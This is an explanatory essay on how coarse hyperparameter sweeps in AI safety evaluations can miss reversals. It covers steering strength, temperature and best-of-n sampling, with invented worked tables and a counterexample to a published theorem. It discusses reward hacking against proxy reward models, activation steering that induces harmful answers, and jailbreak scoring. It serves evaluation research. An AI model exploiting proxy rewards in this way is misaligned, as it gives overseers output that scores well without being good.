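# How coarse hyperparameter sweeps can hide non-monotonic safety behavior in evaluations

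## What a sweep measures and how a reversal goes unseen

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how often the model produces dangerous output, or how well some safeguard prevents it. Every test runs the model under particular settings, such as how random its word choice is, how long the input is, and how many answers the system drafts before it returns one. Researchers call settings that people choose hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the weights that a model learns in training. A setting that an evaluator deliberately changes is a control variable. A sweep is a set of evaluations that differ only in the value of one or more control variables, and the grid is the list of values tried.

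The response curve is the safety measure plotted against the control variable. A sweep measures only a few points on this curve, and the values between and beyond them must be inferred. A reversal is a point where the curve changes from rising to falling or from falling to rising. A coarse grid can miss a reversal that lies between two of its points.

Some evaluations use a single setting. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), which introduces a Bengali-language benchmark, queried 18 models only at temperature 0 because earlier work by Huang and colleagues had shown that changes in such settings alone can move an open model's safety rate from near zero to over 95% on the same prompts. Fixing the setting makes models comparable but leaves the rest of the curve unmeasured, which matters if the operating point, the value at which a developer deploys the system, lies elsewhere. The International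 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), asks evaluators to document and justify their sampling settings, though it wrote that guidance mainly for capability tests.

### Settings that evaluators vary

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Temperature controls how strongly the choice favors the more probable tokens. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance.

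Steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text as the model processes it. Researchers replace the activations **h** with **h** + α**v**, where **v** is a fixed direction and the multiplier α is the steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains that α is hard to choose in practice because the intended behavior never appears if α is too small, and the model's performance collapses if it is too large.

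In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n responses to the same prompt and returns the one that scores highest on a reward model, a network trained to predict which response people would prefer. That score is the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to track is the true reward. Collecting enough human judgments to measure the true reward is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller proxy models on its labels.

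KL divergence measures how far such optimization has moved a model from its starting point. For an original distribution p and an optimized distribution q, it is the average of log(q/p) over responses drawn from q. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as q favors responses that were rare under p. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Many papers compute the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when the model seldom produces the same response twice, but it can be far off otherwise. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, whose divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, for any n.

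How large a sweep looks depends on whether its axis is marked in samples or nats. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 is a 60-fold increase, but by the formula it raises the bound only from 5.9 nats to 10.0.

### Measures of safety

The plainest measure is the refusal rate, the share of responses in which the model declines the request. It is cheap to compute and easy to misread. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared automated graders with human judges on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Graders that only looked for a refusal greatly overstated how well the jailbreaks worked, because a response can fail to refuse and still be of no use to anyone. Souly and colleagues therefore score each response as

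score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Gibberish earns the same zero as a refusal.

The harmful-response rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge finds actually help the person asking. The rate depends on which text the judge reads. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) scores a model's visible reasoning separately from its final answer, since the reasoning can contain harmful instructions even when the answer refuses. It also reports how many responses contain an answer at all, because an empty reply does not count as a successful refusal. A further measure, over-refusal, tracks how often the model declines harmless requests. It is needed because a safeguard can raise the refusal rate on harmful prompts to 100% by making the model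 decline everything.

### Shapes of the response curve

Coarse grids are defensible when the curve is monotonic, meaning it never changes direction. If a harmful-response rate only rises between settings a and b, the measurements at a and b bound every rate in between. Some published curves look like this. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), the success rate of attacks on safety-trained reasoning models generally climbs with temperature, and on one set of jailbreak prompts it climbs steeply above 0.8.

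A saturating curve rises and then levels off. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered a 27-billion-parameter model toward harmful answers and varied the number of independent directions in the intervention. With one direction, none of the responses was both harmful and coherent. The share was 9.90% with seven directions, 13.42% with ten and 13.10% with fifteen. Measuring only the endpoints would still show the increase, but a sweep run entirely on the plateau would make the number of directions appear to have no effect.

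A single-peaked curve rises to one maximum and then falls. Measurements at its two ends don't set an upper limit on the values between them, because the peak can be higher than both.

The same intervention can produce more than one of these shapes. In the theoretical model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze, stronger steering raises the overall probability of the target concept along an S-shaped curve that levels off, while the probability of most individual words rises to a peak and then declines. An evaluator checking whether a curve is monotonic therefore has to specify which measure it plots.

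### A worked example

Harmful help requires a response that both complies with the request and makes sense. Suppose that steering a model with strength x weakens its refusals, and that it also gradually wrecks its prose. Let the probability of compliance be

1 / (1 + exp(−4(x − 1))),

which rises from near 0 to near 1 and passes one half at x = 1. Let the probability of a coherent response be

1 / (1 + exp(4(x − 2))),

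which falls from near 1 to near 0 and passes one half at x = 2. If the two are independent at any given strength, the harmful-response rate is their product. These curves are invented for illustration and describe no real model.

| Strength x | Compliance | Coherence | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.998 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.491 |
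| 1.5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.776 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.491 |
| 2.5 | 0.998 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

An evaluator who tests only steering strengths 0 and 3 finds that the model gives real help with 1.8% of harmful requests at both, and would reasonably report that steering makes no difference to safety. But at strength 1.5, the model gives real help with more than three-quarters of them. The rate peaks in between because it is the product of compliance, which only rises with strength, and coherence, which only falls.

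The two identical readings also have different causes. At strength 0 the model refuses, while at strength 3 it no longer refuses but cannot write a usable answer. If the evaluator had recorded the refusal rate instead, the drop from 98% to almost zero would have raised an alarm, which would have been misleading about strength 3 but correct about the middle of the range.

Harmful behavior in real models can rise and then fall as a setting increases. When Cao and colleagues varied steering strength, the share of coherent harmful responses rose from 0.32% at strength 1 to 37.38% at 2.5, then fell to 0% at 5, where nearly all the output had degenerated.

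### Three ways to miss a reversal

A reversal can lie between grid points, it can lie beyond the range tested, or it can disappear in sampling noise.

The grid of 0 and 3 above fails because the whole peak fits between two neighboring values. Adding points helps, but a partial success can mislead too. A grid of 0, 1, 2 and 3 reveals the danger and puts its maximum at 49%, when the true figure is 78%. Published grids are often about this coarse. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) tested temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 and found that the success rate of attacks rose with temperature in most models, from 87.4% to 90.1% in one of them. Three rising readings fit a monotonic curve. They fit equally well a curve with a peak at 0.8, or one that turns down just above 1.0. (How closely spaced the values need to be depends on how narrow a peak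 the evaluator is prepared to miss.)

A sweep can also miss a reversal because its range is too narrow, and a finer grid doesn't fix that. Sweeping the invented curve from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 would show a smooth rise, with no sign that the curve later falls. Stopping at 0.3 would be worse, because the harmful-response rate there is still under 6%. It is seldom obvious in advance how far a sweep should go. Gao and colleagues worked out a formula for the true reward under best-of-n from data up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 to see whether it still held. Most evaluators have no such formula to extrapolate from, and few would draw 60,000 responses per prompt to check one.

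Each point on a measured curve is noisy because it is estimated from a limited number of responses. If the true harmful-response rate at some setting is 5%, a test with 20 independent responses will contain no harmful ones about a third of the time. Testing each prompt only once adds further error. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) finds that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe, and that decisions flip between refusing and complying more often as temperature rises, with an average flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at 1.0. The readings in a temperature sweep therefore become less reliable as the temperature increases. Even at temperature 0, outputs still differ between runs for reasons such as the way a provider batches requests, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which recommends several trials per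 test item.

Sampling can also hide a real change in the model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that steering may shift the probability of words tied to a concept while those words remain too rare to appear in sampled text, so a measure that counts them looks nearly constant.

Noise can create apparent reversals as well as hide real ones. The fall from 13.42% to 13.10% in the experiment with steering directions is a difference of one response (42 against 41 out of 313), which is too small to indicate a turning point.

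### Hidden hazards and hidden optima

What a missed reversal costs depends on whether the peak is something bad or something good.

A hidden hazard is a dangerous range between two settings that tested safe, as in the worked example. A developer who has tested 0 and 3 and found both safe may well deploy at 1.5 because it seems like a cautious middle. Even deploying at a tested value leaves a risk if the setting can change afterwards. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can pick any temperature or steering strength, and context length grows over a long conversation without anyone choosing it. If a setting is fixed in deployment, a hazard elsewhere on the curve matters much less.

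A coarse sweep can hide an optimum in the same way. The invented curve could also describe steering used as a safeguard on a model that has had no safety training. The rising factor is then the model's inclination to refuse harmful requests, and coherence falls as before. Their product is the share of harmful requests that the model clearly refuses, which is again 1.8% at strength 0, 78% at 1.5 and 1.8% at 3. A team that compares only "off" with "full strength" will conclude that the method is worthless and drop it.

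Best-of-n sampling is the standard example of a curve whose peak people want to find. As the number of samples n grows, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the true reward often rises and then falls because selection increasingly favors responses that the reward model scores too highly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the turning point the hacking threshold and treat it as the best operating point. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a recent example from outside safety, in which the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on a benchmark of school mathematics problems rises and then falls with more samples. Comparing only one sample with the largest budget would understate what the method can do, and tracking only the proxy reward would not reveal the decline.

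Khalaf and colleagues also allow for the opposite case, in which the true reward first declines and improves only past some threshold. A short sweep is then a serious mistake, because the early readings all show harm and the evaluator stops before reaching the settings at which the intervention would have started to help.

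## Mathematical models in which a safety measure rises and then falls

The risk of using a coarse grid depends on how many times the response curve can change direction. A few well-placed settings will bracket the peak if the curve changes direction at most once, but if it can do so repeatedly, an evaluator who has found one peak can't rule out another. Researchers have derived the shape of the curve from explicit assumptions for two control variables, steering strength and the number of samples in best-of-n.

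### Steering and the probability of single words

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze a simplified language model that keeps only the last step. The vocabulary is split into groups of equal size, each representing one concept, and every prompt consists of words from a single concept. The probability that word z comes next is a_z if z belongs to the same concept as the prompt, and a smaller value b_z if it doesn't. The model has no attention layers. Instead, it stores a vector **h** for each prompt and multiplies it by a matrix **W** to get a score for every word. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. They assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal a_z and b_z exactly.

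The steering vector is a difference of means. To steer toward a target concept, take some prompts that belong to it and an equal number that don't, average the vectors in each set, and subtract:

**v** = (average **h** of the positive prompts) − (average **h** of the negative prompts).

Scores are a linear function of **h**, so adding α**v** shifts each word's score by α times a fixed amount. Apart from a constant that cancels in the softmax, that amount is

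M(z) = (average of log p(z) over the positive prompts) − (average of log p(z) over the negative prompts).

After exponentiation, the probability of word z following prompt c becomes

p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) exp(αM(z)) / Σ_w p(w | c) exp(αM(w)).

Steering therefore multiplies each word's probability by a factor specific to that word, then rescales the probabilities so that they still sum to 1. M is positive for every word in the target concept and zero or negative for every other word.

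The rescaling is what produces a peak. Differentiating with respect to α gives

dp_α(z | c)/dα = p_α(z | c) × (M(z) − M̄(α)),

where M̄(α) is the average of M over the words that the steered model would choose. A word gains probability for as long as its M is above this average. But the average itself keeps rising, because its derivative is the variance of M. It climbs from the lowest M in the vocabulary, at very negative strengths, to the highest, at very positive ones. For any word in between, the average overtakes M(z) exactly once. The word's probability rises up to that strength and falls from then on. The exceptions are the words with the very highest M, which only gain, and those with the very lowest, which only lose.

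Off-target words have lower M than target words, so the average M passes theirs sooner and their probability peaks at a lower strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this leaves a useful range of strengths in which off-target words are already becoming less likely while target words are still becoming more likely. The peak's position also depends on the prompt, because the average starts from that prompt's probabilities.

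A small invented example satisfies all of these assumptions. The target concept is refusal, with the words "cannot" and "sorry", and the other concept is compliance, with the words "well" and "sure". The prompt and all the negative prompts are of the compliant kind. Each unit of steering multiplies the weights of "cannot", "sorry", "well" and "sure" by 8, 4, 1/2 and 1/8, respectively, before rescaling.

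| Strength α | "cannot" | "sorry" | "well" | "sure" | Both refusal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 17.8% | 26.5% | 45.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.4% | 27.4% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 46.7% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 65.7% | 32.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

An evaluator who detects refusals by searching for "sorry" would measure 10% at strength 0 and 11% at strength 4, and could easily report that steering has no effect. But the rate rises to about 41% near strength 1.2. Even the rate for "well", which belongs to the wrong concept, rises slightly before it falls.

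A prompt that already belongs to the refusal concept starts with the probabilities in the row for strength 1. For that prompt, the probability of "sorry" peaks at a strength of only about 0.2, so a sweep on one kind of prompt would misplace the peak for the other.

### The target concept as a whole

The last column of the table never turns. If F is the total probability of a concept, then

dF/dα = F(1 − F) × (average M inside the concept − average M outside it).

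For the target concept the final bracket is always positive, since every target word has a positive M and no other word does. The factor F(1 − F) makes growth slow when F is near 0, fastest in the middle and slow again near 1, which gives the S-shape. (The bracket also varies with strength, so the curve is a stretched version of the standard S.)

Whether a reversal appears therefore depends on the measure. A keyword list behaves like the whole concept if it includes the phrase that becomes most likely at high strength. Otherwise, it behaves like a single word.

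Even the total probability of a concept that nobody is steering toward can rise and then fall as steering strength increases. If the concept contains neither the highest-M nor the lowest-M words, this total goes to zero at both extremes of steering, so it must peak somewhere in between. (One sentence in the paper describes the concept as returning to its unsteered value, but the proof gives zero.) The peak may be at a negative strength, where nobody would notice it. If it is at a positive strength, a side effect can appear under moderate steering and disappear under strong steering.

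The quality of the model's predictions follows yet another curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it by cross-entropy, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the text that actually comes next. For small α the increase is approximately

½ × (average variance of M) × α².

The damage has no term proportional to α, so it is almost zero for small amounts of steering and then grows with the square of the strength. In a real transformer it eventually levels off, because the network rescales its activations to a standard size before producing scores. At extreme strengths the steering direction therefore dominates the activations, and the output stops depending on the prompt. Because of this damage, the harmful-response rate can peak even where the concept's own probability never falls, as in the worked example of compliance and coherence.

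### Checks on eleven models

The assumptions are unrealistic, so the experiments matter. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, toward twelve concepts, including evil, lying, sycophancy and joy. For each concept, Google's Gemma 3 12B generated 500 positive texts. The negative texts were either 500 examples of the opposite concept or 500 passages the steered model had generated from an empty prompt.

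The prediction about individual words held up best. For each model and concept, the team plotted the probabilities of the eight words that were most probable at strength 200. Most rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. The pattern also appeared when the team steered only the last position in the prompt and when they built the vector from only ten texts of each kind. When they steered at the final layer, the words that dominated at high strength were those with the most extreme M, as the theory predicts, but this generally did not hold at intermediate layers. The simple model therefore seems to predict the shape of the curves, but it does not reliably predict which words will dominate.

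Evidence for the S-shaped curve is weaker. At each steering strength, the team sampled 32 completions for 12 prompts and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. In the appendix, the team describes the prediction as "more often true than false". Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and results were messier for lying than for joy. The steered model sometimes produced strings of punctuation, which lowered the measured rate.

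When the team steered the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 toward evil, the measured rate jumped early, dipped and then rose again. The judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" in the early outputs as evil, and most of the early jump disappeared once its instructions included examples of related concepts that should not count. An evaluator who finds a reversal should read responses from both sides of it before looking for a cause inside the model. The judge was also originally instructed to accept any related word, even in text that made no sense, so these curves don't measure whether the outputs could be used to cause harm.

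### Noise in the proxy

Noise in the proxy reward, in its standard form, cannot explain reversals in best-of-n sampling. The response with the highest proxy score is partly good and partly lucky, and luck matters more as n grows. This makes optimization less effective, but it cannot make the true reward fall.

Gao and colleagues work through the case under the name regressional Goodhart. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Let the proxy reward be X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response with proxy reward c is

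E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the expected true reward always rises with the proxy reward, but by a smaller amount. Suppose X and Z both have mean 0 and variance 1. The best of 10 responses then averages 2.18 on the proxy and 1.09 on the true reward, and the best of 1,000 averages 4.58 on the proxy and 2.29 on the true reward. The gap between the two doubles while the true reward keeps rising, so a widening gap does not show that a system has passed its peak.

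Gao and colleagues extend the formula to bounded noise, but the true reward must still be normal, and the formula is only approximate. Its error becomes negligible as the bound on the noise shrinks to zero, but large bounded noise can behave quite differently. For example, suppose the true reward has mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model scores 99% of responses exactly right but adds 10 points to a random 1%. The table shows the expected true reward of the selected response.

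| Samples n | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 1.54 |
| 200 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 |

At n = 20, the pool usually contains no overrated response, and the selection is sound. At n = 200, it contains at least one 87% of the time, and that response is selected whether or not it is good. By n = 10,000, the choice is among about 100 overrated responses, and the best of them is very good. The curve changes direction twice even though the noise is bounded and independent of the true reward.

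Small or normally distributed noise alone therefore can't explain an observed fall. Gao and colleagues observed falls, and they think the main cause is what they call extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are no longer reliable. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

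Noise with a heavier tail than the normal distribution can also make the expected true reward rise and then fall. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that what a very high proxy reward implies about the true reward depends on how quickly the probability of large errors falls off. If it falls off slowly enough, an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a superb response. As n grows, the expected true reward then falls back toward the average, which was its value at n = 1.

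### The one-turning-point theorem

Khalaf and colleagues try to settle the shape of the curve without describing the noise at all. They replace each response's proxy reward by its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, so that ranks are uniformly distributed when the model answers once. Let r(u) be the average true reward of responses at rank u. The highest of n uniform ranks has density nu^(n−1), so the expected true reward under best-of-n is

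f(n) = ∫ r(u) n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Their theorem states that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, f is either monotonic or has exactly one interior turning point. It is meant to cover best-of-n and a wider family of selection methods in which a higher setting steadily shifts probability toward higher-ranked responses. Plotting f against KL divergence instead of n does not change the number of turning points, because KL divergence increases with n.

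A corollary sorts the possibilities into four regimes, according to the slope of r at the two ends of the ranking.

| Regime | Slope of r at the lowest rank | Slope of r at the highest rank | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | zero or positive | zero or positive | rises |
| Reward hacking | positive | negative | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | negative | positive | falls, then rises |
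| Immediate decline | zero or negative | zero or negative | falls |

This would make sweeps much easier to design. Once the true reward had clearly risen and begun to fall, evaluators would not need to test larger n, and they could safely use search methods that assume a single peak.

As worded, though, the theorem is false. Let the true reward be 1 for responses with proxy ranks from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.99 to 1, and 0 for all others. This reward is bounded and non-negative. The chance that all n ranks fall below x is x^n, so

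f(n) = 0.8^n − 0.6^n + 1 − 0.99^n.

| Samples n | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.326 |
| 14 | 0.174 |
| 100 | 0.634 |

The curve rises, falls below its starting value, and then climbs to almost twice the height of its first peak. A team that swept n from 1 to 16 would diagnose reward hacking, settle on n = 3, and miss the better results at larger n. The consequences are worse if r marks harmful responses that the proxy happens to favor. In that case, n = 14 looks like the safe choice, with a harmful-response rate of 17%, but later increasing n to 100 raises the rate to 63%.

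Smoothing the jumps in this reward slightly would change f only slightly, so the theorem would still fail. The four regimes don't predict the curve's shape either. Because r is flat at both ends, it meets the conditions for both monotonic improvement and immediate decline, but the curve shows neither.

The gap in the proof is in its last step. Treating n as continuous, the derivative of f is

f′(n) = ∫ r(u) (1/n + log u) n u^(n−1) du.

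The bracket is negative for ranks below e^(−1/n) and positive above, so a small increase in n shifts weight from responses below this dividing point to responses above it. Khalaf and colleagues observe that r(u) times the bracket changes sign at most once as u increases. They then invoke Samuel Karlin's theorem that averaging a function over densities of this kind cannot add sign changes. But Karlin's theorem applies to one fixed function averaged with different weights, and here the function changes with n because the dividing point moves. It lies at rank 0.37 for n = 1, 0.72 for n = 3 and 0.93 for n = 14. In the counterexample, it passes through the lower band of good responses at around n = 3, and from then on that band loses weight, which lowers f. The top band's gain outweighs this loss only after n = 14.

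### When the conclusion does hold

The argument can be repaired by looking at what one extra sample adds. Integration by parts gives

f(n+1) − f(n) = ∫ r′(u) u^n (1 − u) du,

and r′, the slope of true reward against proxy rank, is the same for every n.

Suppose true reward rises with rank up to some point u* and falls after it. Dividing the integral by (u*)^n preserves its sign and replaces u^n with (u/u*)^n. As n grows, this factor shrinks for every rank below u*, where r′ is positive, and grows for every rank above u*, where r′ is negative. The divided integral therefore decreases as n grows, so it can change sign at most once, from positive to negative, and best-of-n has at most one turning point. The same reasoning applies when true reward falls and then rises with rank. If r is monotonic, so is f.

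*Whether or Where?* derives the general version using the same weighting, u^n(1 − u). Karlin's theory applies to this weighting, so averaging r′ with it cannot add sign changes, and the curve f changes direction no more often than r does. In the counterexample, r rises, falls and rises again, and f does the same.

So the conclusion of Khalaf and colleagues holds if true reward is monotonic in proxy rank or has a single turning point. Their synthetic experiment meets this condition by design, because they let true reward decline only among the top-ranked responses. An evaluator can check whether a real reward model meets it without running best-of-n, by scoring one large pool of responses on both rewards and plotting true reward against proxy rank. The reward model that overrates 1% of responses does not meet the condition, because true reward rises through the lower 99% of ranks, drops, and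 rises again within the top 1%.

When an evaluation averages over many prompts, the condition applies to the averaged r. The curves for individual prompts may each have a single peak, but if those peaks are at different ranks, the averaged curve can have several peaks.

Gao and colleagues give an example of how irregularly the gold score can change with n on a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The selected answer scored −0.52 at n = 1 and 0.48 at n = 10, where it was a sponge. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the selected answer was about a tornado and scored −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole and scored 0.55. These are single draws, so they don't show that the expected score changes direction twice, and the trend is much cleaner when averaged over many questions.

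Even when a curve turns only once, the turn may not show until late in a sweep. If the reward model is wrong only within the top 1% of ranks, best-of-n selects from that region 10% of the time at n = 10 and 63% of the time at n = 100. If the fault is confined to the top 0.1%, it reaches the same percentages at about n = 100 and n = 1,000. A sweep therefore has to extend to larger n to show a drop in true reward when the fault is rarer.

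A different selection rule can remove the reversal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) confirms that ordinary best-of-n remains open to reward hacking, and proposes a regularized version that limits how far selection can move from the original model's distribution. The user sets this limit with a parameter M. The method behaves like ordinary best-of-n up to roughly M samples, and beyond that its performance remains monotonic in the number of samples. However, a larger M permits more of the ordinary behavior, so a reversal that disappears from a sweep over n could reappear in a sweep over M.

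## Experiments with a known true score: optimizing against a reward model

To find out whether real reward models meet the conditions for a reversal, an experimenter has to measure the true reward at many settings. This is practical when a gold reward model replaces human judges. In this gold-reward design, the gold model's score is the true reward by definition. The experimenter trains a proxy reward model only on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses, optimizes a language model against the proxy, and scores the results with both reward models.

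With this design, an experimenter can trace a whole response curve and vary one factor at a time, such as the proxy's size, while the gold model stays fixed. The design can't show how far the gold model departs from what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. They add that the results might not transfer to human judges because reward models correlate with one another. If the gold model and the proxy overrate the same responses, the gold score won't reflect some of the damage. A fall in gold reward is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one.

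### Two laws for the true reward

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and trained proxies ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the team held out 10% for testing. In the main experiments, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

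The laws they fitted use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. With the original model's average score set to zero, the true reward is

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ from proxy to proxy. With a higher α, early optimization raises the true score faster, and with a higher β, the proxy's errors reduce the gain sooner. The best-of-n law is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning law peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small amounts of optimization.

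Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted their later results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the law than a good fit to existing data, since a formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves. They found no similarly predictive formula for the proxy reward. It looked nearly linear in d, but a straight line extrapolated badly.

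Larger proxies had a smaller β, and both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with proxy size, so the team could predict the height of the peak for a given size. The size of the model being optimized mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence. (The team tried only these two sizes.)

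Gao and colleagues also warn against applying a KL divergence found with one optimization method to another. In best-of-n, KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needs far more divergence both to improve the model and to damage it. A developer who finds that the true score peaks at 4 nats in best-of-n learns very little about when to stop a reinforcement learning run.

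### A three-point grid on the best-of-n law

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values, and the usual formula KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.896 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.000 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.953 |
| 4,096 | 7.32 | 2.71 | 0.876 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.662 |

The true reward peaks at about n = 147 samples and falls to 0.662 at n = 60,000, well below its value at n = 16. An evaluator who tests only n = 1, 16 and 1,024 would miss this decline. They would measure true rewards of 0, 0.896 and 0.953, which suggest steady improvement with diminishing returns and a small further gain from more samples.

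A different unlucky grid can make the true reward appear to plateau. The parabola is symmetric in d, so every value on the way up recurs on the way down. For example, n = 16 and n ≈ 2,970 give the same true reward. Comparing the optimized system with the original model wouldn't reveal the decline either, because the true reward doesn't fall back to zero, the original model's score, until n reaches about 24 million.

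If the evaluator knew that the law held, the original three readings would be enough to locate the peak. Dividing the best-of-n law by d gives a straight line, R/d = α − βd. R/d is 0.661 at n = 16 and 0.391 at n = 1,024. The line through these two points has intercept 1 and slope −0.25, which puts the peak of R at d = 2. This calculation depends on the law holding, though, and later experiments have found a wider range of shapes.

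### Training directly on preferences

Direct alignment methods have no separate reward model to exploit. They train the language model itself to favor the preferred response in each pair over the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, the best known of these methods, and two variants, IPO and SLiC, that use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the penalty on divergence. Instead of a gold reward, they used a win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 rated the model's summary above the one in the dataset.

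For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. The same happened within single training runs. Runs with a loose penalty often did best after 25% of one pass through the data and then got worse. Since each run had only a few checkpoints, the real peaks could have come noticeably earlier or later.

Reversals did not occur in every case. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The evidence for a particular formula is also weaker than the evidence that the true score rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

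Rafailov and colleagues attribute the damage to how little the training data constrains the model. Suppose the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring response A to B and the other B to A, and the original model gives the two equal probability. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever A and B have equal probability, however small. The model can therefore move nearly all its probability to a third, unrated response without changing the loss. The usual training statistics also gave little warning in the summarization runs. With DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones had little or no relation to its win rate.

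### Proxies that never help

Khalaf and colleagues returned to best-of-n with much smaller proxies of 44 million parameters. Their gold model was AlpacaRM, an existing reward model trained on human preferences. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% label noise, and repeated each training run with four random seeds. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, enough to estimate the true reward at every n without drawing new samples.

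For some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell. For others, it fell from the start, so the best choice was to use no selection. The two cases call for different remedies, but a sweep that starts at n = 16 may show only a decline in both. In the second case, an evaluator who assumes an earlier peak will look for a useful setting that doesn't exist.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment on 60,000 responses to one prompt, in which the proxy went wrong only among the top-ranked responses. Even when only the top 5% were affected, ordinary best-of-n did noticeably worse than a softened version that chooses randomly among the n responses but favors higher-scoring ones. From roughly n = 50, the softened version's expected true reward was about 10% higher. To find the best setting, they solved for the point where the true reward stops rising, relying on their one-turning-point theorem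 to rule out a second peak.

### More preference data, later peak

None of these experiments gives a rule for how far to optimize against a proxy trained on a given number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues varied that number but found no clean relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence in nats, and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

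σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

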